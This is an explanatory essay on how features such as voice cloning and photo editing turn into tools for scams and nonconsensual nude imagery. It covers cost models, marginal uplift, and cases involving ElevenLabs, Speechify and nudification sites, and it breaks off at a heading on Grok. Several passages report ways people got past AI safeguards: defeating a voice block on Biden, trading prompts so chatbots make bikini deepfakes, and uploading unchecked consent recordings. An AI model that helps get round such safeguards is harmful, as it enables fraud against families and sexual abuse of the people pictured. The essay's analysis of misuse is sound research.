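# How harmless product features become tools for fraud and abuse, and whether developers can see it coming

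## What it means for a product feature to become a misuse capability

Voice-cloning software uses a recording of someone speaking to produce new speech in the same voice. Companies such as ElevenLabs, which launched its tool in 2023, sell it for audiobooks, dubbing and video narration. Fraudsters use the same kind of software to call parents in their child's voice and claim to need money at once. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes documented cases in which ordinary people paid fraudsters posing as a loved one, and others in which executives authorised transfers of millions.

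A *feature* is something a product lets its users do, such as copy a voice or edit a photograph. It becomes a *misuse capability* when the same function makes fraud or abuse possible, cheaper or more common. For example, software that copies a voice works the same way for an audiobook as for a fraudulent phone call. The *transfer* is the shift from the intended use to the harmful one. A *safeguard* is anything in the product that makes the harmful use harder, such as a consent check, a refusal, a filter or an identity check.

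Definitions of misuse differ. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines it as the intentional use of AI to bring about harmful outcomes, which excludes accidents and incompetence, and acknowledges that people will disagree about what is harmful. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) adds the condition that the user must be acting against the developer's wishes. The use of DeepNude, a program built to strip the clothes from people in photographs, was misuse under the first definition but not the second, because its users did harm on purpose but did what the developer intended. There was no transfer from innocent to harmful use in that case, because the program never had an innocent use. The question of whether developers can anticipate misuse arises with products they built for another purpose.

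### Three routes from use to harm

A photo-editing feature does harm directly when a user uploads a picture of a stranger and asks for a nude version without that person's consent. This is *nudification*, the use of AI to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a nude or sexualised image. The image harms the person pictured even if nobody believes it is real. Bengio and colleagues make this point about sexual images of children, and it means that tools that detect or label synthetic pictures cannot solve the problem.

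A cloned voice in a phone scam supplies only one step of an older crime. The caller still needs a telephone number, a plausible emergency and a way to collect the money. Anderljung and Hazell call such a sequence the Misuse Chain. An offender acquires the necessary capabilities, some of them AI and some not, and carries out the misuse. Harm then reaches a victim, and somebody responds. A bank can break this chain by delaying a suspicious transfer, without any change to the voice software. The software's developer handles only one link, where a clip of a frightened young man saying that he has crashed the car could be meant for either a fraud or a radio play.

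Coding assistants become misuse capabilities in a third way, because a general skill can serve any goal. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of a question about the most effective ways to hack a particular network. An intruder might ask it, but so might a security specialist whom the network's owner has hired to find its weak points. The two differ in intention and permission, which may not appear in the text of the question.

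These differences determine how much a safeguard can achieve, because nearly every measure against misuse also hinders honest users. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and express it as a product of two ratios. The first is the total harm of the misuses divided by the total value of the legitimate uses. The second is the safeguard's effect on misuses divided by its effect on legitimate uses. If the product is above 1, the harm the safeguard prevents is greater than the value it removes.

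Suppose, using invented numbers, that a photo editor receives one abusive request for every 1,000 honest ones, and each abuse does 100 times as much harm as an honest edit does good. For every 1,000 honest requests, a filter that stops 90% of the abuse and wrongly blocks 3% of the honest edits prevents harm equal to the good of 90 honest edits and blocks 30, so it is worth having. Now suppose a coding assistant has the same mix of users and the same balance of harm and benefit per request. Honest and malicious requests for code often read alike, so a filter that stops 90% of the malicious ones might also block 60% of the honest ones. It would then block 600 honest requests to prevent harm equal to the good of 90. Real products will not share the same mix of users, and nobody knows these quantities with much precision, but the comparison suggests why a blunt refusal suits a request to undress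 someone in a photo better than a request for network code.

### When a crime pays

An offender who wants money has a reason to try a crime when

chance of success × gain > cost of the attempt.

Suppose a scam works on one person in a hundred and brings in $5,000 when it works, so each attempt is worth $50 on average. If an attempt costs the offender $200, mostly in his own time, he loses an average of $150 per attempt and has no reason to start. If software lowers the cost to $1, he makes an average of $49 per attempt, even though the victims are no more gullible and the payoff is no larger.

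The fall in cost also changes whom the scammer can afford to target. At $200 an attempt, the scam has to succeed at least once in 25 tries to break even, but at $1 it only has to succeed once in 5,000, so it becomes worth calling people who would almost never fall for it. The $200 that used to buy one attempt now buys 200, two of which can be expected to succeed.

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar model to attacks on computers. The value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a weakness and building a way to exploit it. That up-front cost has pushed criminals towards very popular software. A program with 10,000 users is cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so attacking the smaller program is rarely worth the effort. For the same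 reason, attackers have had to choose between a crude scheme aimed at everybody and a tailored one aimed at somebody rich. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, make tailoring cheap, so attackers face less of a trade-off. One example is *phishing*, the use of deceptive messages to extract passwords or money. According to *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), automating the research on each victim brings the time needed for a personalised message close to that for a generic one.

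Errors matter less to a criminal than to an ordinary customer. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a model's mistakes ruin 10% of attempted attacks, the attacker loses only about 10% of the value. A product that is too unreliable for a hospital or a bank can therefore still be good enough for fraud.

Five things make misuse easier. The first is needing less input, as when a tool works from one snapshot or a short clip where an older one needed a whole collection. The second is needing less skill. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, observe that once somebody has adapted an image model to make sexual pictures and shared it, people without expertise can use it far more easily than Photoshop. The third is rapidly falling prices. In a test on a large archive of company emails, Carlini and colleagues found that OpenAI's small model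 GPT-4o mini picked out sensitive data more precisely than the original GPT-4 had at launch, at a hundredth of the price. The fourth is speed, since a convincing fake photograph used to take an experienced editor a long time. The fifth is built-in distribution. When an image generator is part of a social network, as Grok's editing feature was on X, users can make and publish a picture in almost one step.

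The qualities that make a tool useful for abuse are also selling points, which makes trouble hard to spot early. A podcaster wants a voice tool that is quick, cheap and easy to use, and that works from a short clip. A developer can therefore learn little from a fall in cost without asking which crimes the old cost was limiting.

The model describes offenders who want money, but much image abuse has other motives, such as revenge, bullying or sexual gratification, that can't sensibly be given a dollar value. Difficulty still matters in these cases, perhaps more, because a schoolboy acting on impulse may give up at the first obstacle. The model also predicts only the incentive to commit a crime, not how many crimes will occur. A fraudster who can place a thousand calls for $1,000 may still have no safe way to receive victims' money.

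### Marginal uplift

*Marginal uplift* is what a product adds to what offenders could already do. It can be almost nothing even when a crime committed with the product is very profitable. If a free tool had already cut the cost of the invented scam to $1, a second tool that cut it to the same amount would change very little.

Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea into a six-step procedure. An analyst names the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk that exists without the new model, describes the existing defences, presents evidence that the model adds to that risk, estimates how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions. When the group applied these steps to seven published studies of misuse, they found six incomplete. Those six were not necessarily wrong, but none could show on its own that the models had raised the risk.

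The group reached different conclusions in its own two worked cases. Both concerned models with *open weights*, whose files anyone can download and run, so the developer cannot withdraw them or monitor their use. The group judged the added risk of sexualised fakes of real people considerable, because users could tune the new models to depict a specific person and run them on a phone or laptop. It reached this view even though people had long used Photoshop to make such fakes, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had already produced more than 100,000 of women. It judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws low, because attackers already had good tools for finding them and defenders could use the models as well.

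The second verdict dates from February 2024 and now looks weaker. Two years later, Bengio and colleagues reported growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in real cyber operations. Kapoor and colleagues had said themselves that the answer would change as models improved, which is why a finding of low uplift needs a date.

The choice of baseline can mislead as well. A developer who compares each new model with the last one may find a small, acceptable increase every time while the total rises steeply, a problem that Bengio and colleagues describe as compounding. The usual way to measure the increase is an *uplift study*, which compares how well people do a task with an AI system and with, say, only an internet search. This suits questions of skill, such as whether a novice can now write working malware, better than it suits cheap fraud. If the scam script is no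 better than before but the offender can afford 200 times as many calls, a comparison of single attempts will show no increase.

### Acting before the effects are known

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the dilemma now named after him. Early in the life of a technology, people can still steer it easily, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Fast adoption shortens the early phase. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) notes that generative AI has spread through workplaces faster than personal computers or the commercial internet did, so systems may become entrenched before anyone has examined them properly. Collingridge thought the dilemma could be escaped, as *If Innovation in AI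 Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) also stresses. He advised people to keep several options open and to prefer decisions that they could later correct. Genus and Stirling add that knowledge of a class of similar decisions may be enough to avoid a big mistake, even without knowledge of the particular technology. In the case of fraud, it was already known before voice cloning that people send money to callers they take for family.

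Developers have a few standard ways to learn more while a product is still easy to change. In *red teaming*, people or programs try to make the product do harm so that the developer can fix the faults. In a *staged release*, the developer gives the product to a small group first and widens access as evidence comes in. A *system card* is the developer's published account of the tests and safeguards behind a model, and outsiders can check the model's later record against it. Once a developer releases a model's weights openly, it can no longer correct the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe this step as one-way, because a company can open a closed model whenever it likes but can never close an open one.

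### The four tests of anticipation

An old article that warned of a product scandal is weak evidence of foresight, because someone can find one after almost any scandal. In 2023 Anderljung and Hazell wrote that people could use image generators to remove clothing from existing pictures. That accurately describes later abuses, but DeepNude, an app that did this, already existed, and the same paper also lists automated phishing, propaganda, repressive surveillance, autonomous weapons and new toxins. A developer who read that list before a launch would not have learned which misuse justified a delay. Anderljung and Hazell were not trying to forecast what would happen to any one product, and they warn that misuses are hard to foresee. But in hindsight a critic could pick out the one line that came true and say the harm was predicted.

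A *misuse forecast* is a more demanding thing, a written judgement, made before release, of how people will abuse a product and how often. Four questions test whether anticipation was good enough to be useful:

1. Did anyone name the misuse in advance?
2. Did they rate it as likely?
3. Did they tie it to this product?
4. Did the developer act on it before release?

Naming a possible misuse of a feature is easier than rating how likely it is. A forecaster who rates the likelihood can be wrong, unlike one who says only that the misuse "could" happen. The rating also has to account for the number of users. If one user in 10,000 is an abuser, a product with ten million users has a thousand abusers.

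The particular product matters because its design changes how hard the crime is to commit. Two voice-cloning tools need different forecasts if one accepts any clip from the internet and the other requires the speaker to read a new sentence aloud. Shah and colleagues describe *threat modelling*, a practice close to what the second and third questions require. Analysts write out the most plausible ways a given kind of offender could cause harm with a system's capabilities, and estimate the expected damage.

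Action is the hardest of the four to judge from outside. A clause in the terms of service that forbids impersonation puts no obstacle in a fraudster's way, so it should count for much less than a consent check, a narrower feature or a postponed launch. A collection of well-known cases will also overstate how often developers fail to anticipate abuse, because when a developer foresees an abuse and designs it out, there are no victims and usually no news story.

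## Voice cloning and impersonation

### From a short sample to a new sentence

A speech model learns from recordings and their transcripts which sounds go with which written words. At first it produces noise, as the podcast Twenty Thousand Hertz explains. With more matched text and audio, it improves until it can pronounce sentences that nobody has recorded. A model trained on one person's recordings will speak only in that person's voice.

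To copy any voice, developers train on many speakers and divide the work between two programs. The first, a *speaker encoder*, turns a recording into a list of numbers, often a few hundred of them, that describes how the speaker sounds regardless of the words. Developers train it until two clips of one person give nearly the same list and clips of two different people do not. The second program, the speech model, receives this list together with the text. Engineers call the model *conditioned* on the list, because the numbers steer the pitch, timbre and accent of whatever comes out:

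speaker numbers = encoder(sample)

new speech = speech model(text, speaker numbers)

Neither program has to change for a new speaker. A user supplies a clip, the encoder produces a new list within seconds, and the speech model can then read any text aloud in that voice. Some recent systems drop the list and have the speech model continue from the clip, which makes little difference to the user.

The clip can be short because the speech model has already learned most of what is required from other voices. In Scientific American's *New AI Tech Can Mimic Any Voice*, Alexandre de Brébisson, a co-founder of the Montreal start-up Lyrebird, explained that "different voices share a lot of information". Lyrebird's system had learned pronunciation from hours of other people's speech, so it used a new sample only to learn what was distinctive about that speaker's voice.

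The two lines above work the same way regardless of whose voice is used or what the text is for. A dubbing studio keeps the numbers for an actor's voice and changes the text to Spanish. An audiobook publisher combines a narrator's numbers with the text of a book. People with ALS, a disease that gradually takes away speech, can record themselves early and keep using their own voice after they lose it. Rupal Patel, who founded the voice company VocalID, described this practice, called "banking" a voice, at a 2020 workshop that VentureBeat covered. John Costello of Boston Children's Hospital said at the same event that a good synthetic voice also lets these patients operate voice-controlled devices at home. A fraudster can use the same method to turn the numbers from a stranger's video into a spoken plea for bail money.

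### How much speech a copy needs

Adobe's VoCo, a research project demonstrated in 2016, needed about 20 minutes of someone's speech to clone their voice, according to The Register's *What's that, Adobe?* (2016). A year later, Lyrebird needed one minute. By January 2020, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was describing near-perfect clones made from less than five seconds of speech, MeriTalk reported. In early 2023, Vice found that the ElevenLabs website asked for a clean sample of over a minute. OpenAI's Voice Engine, which the company withheld from general release in 2024, needed 15 seconds. Speechify's voice-cloning product, on sale in 2026, accepts samples of 5 to 60 seconds, according to Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026).

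| Year | System | Speech needed | Status at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Adobe VoCo | about 20 minutes | research demonstration |
| 2017 | Lyrebird | 1 minute | start-up's system, intended for developers |
| 2020 | technology described by the FTC | under 5 seconds | no particular product |
| 2023 | ElevenLabs beta | over 1 minute | open to the public |
| 2024 | OpenAI Voice Engine | 15 seconds | withheld from general release |
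| 2026 | Speechify | 5 to 60 seconds | open to the public |

The amount of audio reportedly needed to clone a voice hasn't fallen steadily, partly because the figures measure different things. A company's minimum is the shortest clip its software accepts, which may be much shorter than the clip needed to fool a relative. Lyrebird's voices, cloned from one minute of audio, buzzed, sounded faintly robotic and had no breathing sounds, as the speech researcher Timo Baumann told Scientific American. The three-second figure often quoted in news stories comes from McAfee, which sells security software. McAfee reported an "85% match" with the original speaker, but that isn't the probability that the clone would fool someone who knows the speaker.

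For crime, the important step was probably the cut from 20 minutes to one in the speech needed to clone a voice. It extended the people who could be impersonated from actors, politicians and some executives, who have 20 minutes of clean speech on record, to almost anybody who has posted videos of themselves talking. The later cut to five seconds added people who have left little more than a voicemail greeting, and it saved offenders some searching.

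Critics of the early systems worried about falsified evidence. Eddy Borges Rey, a media theorist at the University of Stirling, was "horrified" by VoCo because lawyers and journalists rely on recordings as evidence. Adobe answered that it would use watermarks. Lyrebird also listed falsified court evidence as a risk on its ethics page, along with the risk that someone could use the software to assume another person's identity.

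### What the FTC's speakers predicted in 2020

The FTC held a public workshop on voice cloning on 28 January 2020, three years before ElevenLabs released its product. The agency's blog post announcing the event described the family-emergency scam, in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble, and the "CEO scam", in which a supposed boss tells an employee to transfer money. The workshop's page, *You Don't Say* (2020), adds that cloning might make both harder to recognise.

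Mona Sedky, a Justice Department lawyer who specialised in online fraud, made the most useful prediction, because she gave a reason for it. She said cybercriminals had mostly avoided talking to their victims because conversation leaves traces and takes time, and because many criminals are bad at it. A foreign fraudster with an accent, for example, will struggle to pass as somebody's grandson. Software that supplies a convincing voice weakens the last two obstacles. In terms of the inequality in the previous section, Sedky expected a higher chance of success and a lower cost per attempt. She told the workshop that there were "almost guaranteed criminal uses of this technology" and predicted more grandparent scams and more *business email compromise*, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment. She also expected criminals to follow up a deceptive email with a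 phone call in a trusted voice.

Some evidence supported her. The security firm Symantec had reported at least three frauds with faked voices in September 2019. Another speaker, Rebecca Damon of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, described a broadcaster who discovers a recording of herself saying something she never said.

At the workshop, Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University of Albany, predicted that within five years people would have heard enough fakes to "develop some kind of immune system". That forecast has not held up well. The supporting research concerned people who learned to spot fake photographs when told whether they had guessed right, and a parent who gets one scam call has had no such practice. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes how Deborah Del Mastro, a Californian mother, heard what she took for her daughter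 sobbing on the phone, followed a stranger's instructions for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico. Her daughter had been at work all day. Kimberly Hyun, who studies voices and persuasion at the University of Cincinnati, told Arshad that people lower their defences when a voice has a familiar timbre, so exposure to celebrity fakes may do little to protect them.

Judging from the accounts in VentureBeat and MeriTalk, the speakers also misjudged who the first users would be. They talked about fraudsters, blackmailers, stock manipulators and hostile states. Nobody in those accounts described a free website where people would make cloned voices of film stars recite slurs for fun, or predicted how much fraud would grow or when.

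### Ten days at ElevenLabs

On 23 January 2023, ElevenLabs (2023) announced its public beta as a way for writers and publishers to narrate long texts. The company's longer-term aim was automatic dubbing. The beta also let users clone existing voices. In *Artificial intelligence makes voice cloning easy*, Lajka (2023) reported for the Associated Press that anonymous users could at first do this for free.

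Clips appeared on the web forum 4chan on Sunday the 29th, six days after the announcement. In one, a voice like the actress Emma Watson's read from *Mein Kampf*. In another, a voice like the commentator Ben Shapiro's made racist remarks about the politician Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Vice found a post that included a wide selection of clips and a link to the ElevenLabs beta. The link is circumstantial evidence that the clips were made with the company's tool, but AFP's *AI voice tool 'misused' as deepfakes flood web forum* (2023) describes many more posts that mentioned ElevenLabs, which soon admitted to a problem.

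It did so on Monday the 30th, in a tweet that began "Crazy weekend". ElevenLabs wrote that most people were using the technology well but that it saw "an increasing number of voice cloning misuse cases", and it asked Twitter users for their thoughts. It said that it could trace any clip to the account behind it. Engadget's *A new AI voice tool is already being abused* lists the further measures under consideration:

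- asking for payment details or an identity document before a user could clone a voice
- having users prove their right to a voice, for instance by submitting a sample in which the speaker reads a prompted text
- withdrawing the cloning tool and checking each request by hand

By Tuesday some 4chan users were complaining that ElevenLabs had banned them. On Wednesday 1 February the company announced that it would stop free users from creating custom voices, release a tool to detect generated audio, and ban accounts reported for harmful content, according to The Verge's *4chan users embrace AI voice clone tool to generate celebrity hatespeech* (2023).

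ElevenLabs had moved quickly, but it chose the measures that interfered least with cloning. Requiring a payment card discourages pranksters and gives investigators a name to start from, but it doesn't show that the person on the recording has agreed. Detection and bans apply only after someone has made the clip, and a grandparent frightened by a phone call will not run it through a detector. Monday's tweet had included two ideas that addressed consent, the prompted text and the manual check, but ElevenLabs announced neither on Wednesday.

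Later that month, a doctored video that seemed to show President Joe Biden attacking transgender people drew hundreds of thousands of views. The Associated Press used a free online model to imitate the actors Daniel Craig and Jennifer Lawrence in a few minutes, so a paywall at ElevenLabs could not stop a determined person from cloning a voice.

### The New Hampshire robocall

In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received automated calls in which an imitation of Biden's voice urged them to skip the state's presidential primary. 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed* traces part of the production to ElevenLabs' tools. The calls came nearly a year after the fake Biden video and the company's first round of safeguards.

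ElevenLabs responded with a "no-go voices" policy, which forbade users to clone politicians running for office. Reporters at 404 Media then tested the block on Biden's voice and got around it easily. Even a reliable block, which might stop the next political robocall, would not have helped Del Mastro. A company can list the candidates and compare each new sample with their voices, but it has no such list of everybody's children.

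The same message was still easy to produce in the summer of 2026 on a competitor's service, Speechify. Testers for the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, used it to clone Biden's voice from a recorded speech and generate the words of the New Hampshire call in that voice.

### Six products and their consent checks

Consumer Reports, a non-profit product-testing organisation, examined six voice-cloning services in March 2025: Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. To simulate cloning a voice without the speaker's consent, its researchers took existing audio of a Consumer Reports employee and tried to clone it on each service (IT Brew, 2025).

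ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify let users clone a voice after they ticked a box, or made a similar statement, to confirm that they had the legal right to it. Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript required only a name and an email address to open an account, according to Claburn's report on the Consumer Reports study. *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concludes that four of the six companies had failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning because they relied on a ticked box. It asks the industry for a technical means of confirming the speaker's consent.

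Resemble AI and Descript had tried to prevent people from cloning a voice without consent. Resemble AI required users to record the voice live instead of uploading a file, but it accepted a recording that researchers played aloud from a computer. Descript required the speaker to read a specific consent statement, which is much harder to find online than ordinary speech. NBC Miami noted that an impostor could still fake the statement by first cloning the voice with another service.

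So the strength of Descript's check depends on its competitors, because four other companies in the same study would have produced the fake consent for anyone who ticked a box. A careful firm can prevent its own product from being used in a crime, which is worth something, but it can do little to reduce the number of crimes while a careless firm offers the same feature at a similar price.

Requiring a spoken statement also shuts out honest users who have already lost their voice and have only old recordings, such as the film critic Roger Ebert, who used synthetic speech after jaw surgery. They are among the people with the best claim to the technology. A company could handle their requests by hand, since there are unlikely to be many. ElevenLabs once proposed doing this for all cloning requests.

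Speechify appears to have added a check since the study. Its cloning page now shows the user a script to read aloud. But UCLA law students who tested it for the Consumer Federation of America in 2026 found that the software did not compare the recording with the script, so a user could say anything. A user could also skip the recording and upload a file. The user then ticked the same box as before. The students also had the site's cloned and ready-made voices read a series of known scam scripts. In one, a tearful grandchild needs $5,000 for bail, and in another, a boss stuck in a meeting wants gift cards. The students reported no refusals for those scripts.

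These findings come from a draft complaint seeking regulatory action against Speechify, so they represent one side of a dispute, but the tests are simple enough for anyone to repeat. The prices also fit the earlier argument about cost. The cheapest plan with cloning costs $19 a month, and the complaint alleges that Speechify charges for a full year at once, or $228. One successful scam using the bail script would bring in more than twenty times that amount. Cliff Weitzman founded Speechify to help with his own dyslexia.

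The information on the other companies is older. When Arshad wrote about cloning tools in October 2026, she still relied on the 2025 assessment to describe what ElevenLabs, Lovo and PlayHT required.

### What the loss figures can show

Writers often quote large totals from American agencies next to stories about cloned voices. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 1,008,597 complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. The FBI marked 22,364 of these complaints, with losses of $893 million, as related to AI.

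| Type of fraud | All reported losses | Losses with a reported AI link | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Technical or customer support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence, including family emergencies | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
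| All complaints | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

Cloned voices account for an unknown and perhaps small part of the $893 million. About 70% of it comes from investment fraud, where criminals use fake voices but also fake celebrity videos and chatbots that keep up thousands of conversations. The figure for business email compromise combines losses from machine-written emails and cloned voices. The closest figure for the crime Sedky described, a call from a supposed relative in trouble, is "over $5 million" for distress scams. It is unclear from the wording whether that covers all distress scams or only those with a suspected clone. If every victim lost as much as Del Mastro, $5 million would mean about 930 victims.

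The true number is surely higher, though nobody knows by how much. A complaint counts as AI-related only if something in it points to AI, and a person who thinks he has just heard his son crying has little reason to suspect software. The FBI argues that the gap between $632 million and the more than $8 billion lost to all investment fraud shows that many victims don't realise AI was involved. But the gap doesn't show this, because it would be the same if most of the fraudsters hadn't used AI. Victims may also blame AI wrongly. Someone who thought he recognised a voice on a bad line may suspect a clone when he actually heard an accomplice crying convincingly, a trick that worked before cloning existed.

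There is also no trend to examine, because the 2025 edition of the FBI report was the first to give a loss figure for AI (KTVU, *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*, 2026).

The FTC's figures go back further but don't show how many scams used cloned voices. In 2025 the FTC (2026) received more than a million reports of *imposter scams*, in which the fraudster pretends to be someone the victim trusts. Reported losses rose by nearly 20% to $3.5 billion. A later FTC release reported a nearly threefold increase since 2020, the same period in which voice cloning became cheap. But reports of government impersonation rose by 40% partly because of fake text messages about unpaid road tolls, and some of the costliest schemes start with a false security alert from a bank. The $3.5 billion therefore can't be cited as the cost of voice cloning, because it includes many scams that didn't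 need a cloned voice.

Many victims never contact an agency, but a survey can still count them. Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance estimated that 15 million American adults lost about $68 billion to scams in 2025, more than four times the roughly $16 billion in the FTC's reports. Arshad reports that respondents linked 12% of the scams to AI or a deepfake. That percentage also depends on what victims noticed, and it does not separate voices from pictures or text.

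The evidence therefore supports a modest version of Sedky's forecast. Criminals do seem to use cloned voices in the two frauds she named, but official statistics cannot yet show whether this has made those frauds more common.

### Voice cloning against the four tests

After the 4chan clips, PC Gamer's *AI company promises changes* asked who could have predicted this and answered "Literally, anyone." That is fair, at least as a claim about what kinds of misuse were predictable. Lyrebird had warned about stolen identities in 2017, and a federal agency had described the family-emergency call and the CEO scam on its website in 2020. The use of celebrity voices for hate speech was less clearly foreseen, although Damon's example of the broadcaster came close.

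The record is weaker on likelihood. Sedky deserves credit for a rating as strong as "almost guaranteed", but it applies only to whether any criminal would use the technology. She would have been right whether there were a few dozen cases or a few million. A company choosing between a ticked box and a spoken consent statement needed some idea of how many to expect.

The workshop could not have tied its warnings to ElevenLabs' product, which did not yet exist. That job fell to the company, which knew the relevant facts from its own design: a sample of about a minute, no charge, no identity check, and no proof of consent. Each of these made misuse easier, and together they opened it to people who would never have bothered to install software. ElevenLabs' ability to trace clips to accounts is the one sign in the public record that it had thought about abuse beforehand. But as long as people could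 use the tool anonymously and for free, an account might not identify its user. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics at Berkeley, told Lajka that the industry's approach was "let's put it on the internet and see what happens next". ElevenLabs asked Twitter for ideas on the seventh day, which suggests that it had no forecast of misuse to work from.

Other developers had acted earlier on the same information. At the 2020 workshop, Ashish Jaiman of Microsoft said that customers could create a voice clone only after showing that the speaker had consented, and that the company could cut off customers who misused the service. A consent requirement was therefore practical three years before the ElevenLabs beta, at least for a large company with business customers. Microsoft's rule protected few people outside its own service, however. When CBS News reported on cloned-voice scams, Microsoft's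 newer speech model, VALL-E, was still closed to the public, but similar tools from ElevenLabs and Resemble AI were already available.

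## Image editing and the undressing of real people

*Instruction-based editing* lets a user change a photograph by describing the change in words, such as "make the jacket red". A clothing shop can show one garment in ten colours without ten photo shoots, and a family can remove a stranger from a holiday snap. The same feature can put a woman in a bikini she never wore, or replace her clothes with an invented naked body. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X did this to real people on a very large scale.

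### How a sentence changes part of a picture

Many image generators are *diffusion models*. In training, software adds random noise to a picture, and the model learns to estimate that noise so that the software can subtract it and recover the picture. To create a new picture, the software starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time, often over dozens of steps, using a text description to guide each step.

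An editing model also receives the original photograph:

edited picture = model(photograph, instruction)

Developers can train an image-editing model on examples that each contain a picture, an instruction and the edited picture. One example might combine a street in summer, the words "make it snow" and the same street under snow. The model scores badly if the snow is missing or a shop sign has changed, so it learns to alter what the instruction mentions and copy the rest.

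An older technique, *inpainting*, makes this division explicit. The user marks the area to change, and the software turns the marking into a *mask*, which has the value 1 at every pixel to replace and 0 at every pixel to keep. For each pixel,

result = mask × generated pixel + (1 − mask) × original pixel

If the mask covers a jacket, the formula puts a generated jacket inside the masked area and leaves the rest of the photograph, including the face, unchanged. With instruction-based editing, the user doesn't need to draw a mask because the model can locate the jacket from the user's words.

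A photo of a clothed person doesn't show the body underneath, so undressing software has to make it up. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) describes these tools as predicting the body beneath the clothes. The resulting image combines the person's real face and surroundings with a guess based on other people's bodies.

Photographs edited to undress someone are hard to detect because most of each image is genuine. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, searched a 4chan board for AI-made sexual images of real people. A commercial detector caught 13,539 pictures, but it could miss undressed photographs, so the researchers trained a second detector for undressing alone. It found another 2,363.

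### Consent and content

Software changes a dress in a photo the same way it removes one. It locates the clothing, generates something in its place and keeps everything else. Gibson's group therefore classed clothes-changing as a form of undressing tool. Five of the 20 nudification sites the group studied offered this feature, four of them for free.

Ordinary editing products can also be misused to undress people in images. In *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies online harm, lists the clothes-changers used in the fashion industry among the tools open to misuse. It also found articles on the best ways to undress people that recommended general photo and video editors.

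The shop's edit differs from the abuse in what the finished picture shows and whether the person in it agreed. Software can roughly check the content by scanning each result for nudity before the user sees it, but the image contains no evidence of consent. A swimwear company that puts its hired model in a new bikini and a man who does the same to a colleague may type the same words and receive almost the same picture.

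A nudity filter does not stop bikini edits. To stop those, a developer must either refuse them for all real people, which also blocks a swimwear company's legitimate edits, or look for evidence of consent outside the picture. Refusing them all seems unlikely to inconvenience many honest users of a general chatbot, since few need to put a real person in a bikini.

### From DeepNude to the nudification trade

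The DeepNude app appeared in 2019. According to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, it worked only on female bodies because its developer had trained it only on pictures of women. Most sexual fakes at the time were made by *face-swapping*, which puts one person's face on another's body in a picture or video. Cui's group notes that these tools required considerable technical skill. Few people could use them well, and their targets were mainly famous women. At its peak in 2023, MrDeepFakes, the leading forum for such fakes, held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people.

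Diffusion models with open weights, such as Stable Diffusion, removed most of the need for skill. Users adapted them to particular people with *LoRA*, which trains a small add-on file instead of the whole model and could work with as few as 20 photographs. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue cites a count of nearly 35,000 downloadable models of real people since late 2022. According to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*, general-purpose models made a single photograph enough in 2023.

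Businesses packaged this technology for people who would never install a model themselves. In July 2024, Gibson and colleagues went through 20 nudification websites as a customer would. They uploaded no photographs, so their findings concern what the sites advertised. Nineteen of the sites specialised in undressing women. On the cheapest paid plans, an image cost $0.31 on average and as little as $0.06. One site charged $20 for human "experts" to use AI tools on the customer's behalf. Full automation had cut the price to about a sixty-fifth of that. Ten of the 20 sites stated that the user needed the pictured person's consent, but none verified it.

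By March 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue had found 181 sites, with a combined total of more than 40 million unique visitors a month. That total may count some people more than once, because a customer disappointed by one site can easily try another.

The victims had also changed. In 41 days of posts from early 2026, Cui and colleagues found that 55.8% of the sexual fakes on the 4chan board showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. The comparison exaggerates the shift because much of the earlier research studied MrDeepFakes, which allowed only celebrities as targets. The classifier used to distinguish celebrities from other people was also only 88% accurate. But even a much smaller shift would mean that many users were now targeting people they knew.

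Reports of such misuse extended to mainstream chatbots in December 2025. Mwende (2025), in *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes*, summarised a WIRED report that people had used Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT to turn photographs of clothed women into bikini pictures. Users had traded prompts in a Reddit thread. According to the U.S. Senate's *Oversight Letter on NCII Deepfakes on Social Media* (2026), one such exchange took place in a community dedicated to evading AI safety measures. These users had to look for a way round the safeguards, whereas a few days later people could make such images on X without doing so.

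### Grok, 29 December to 14 January

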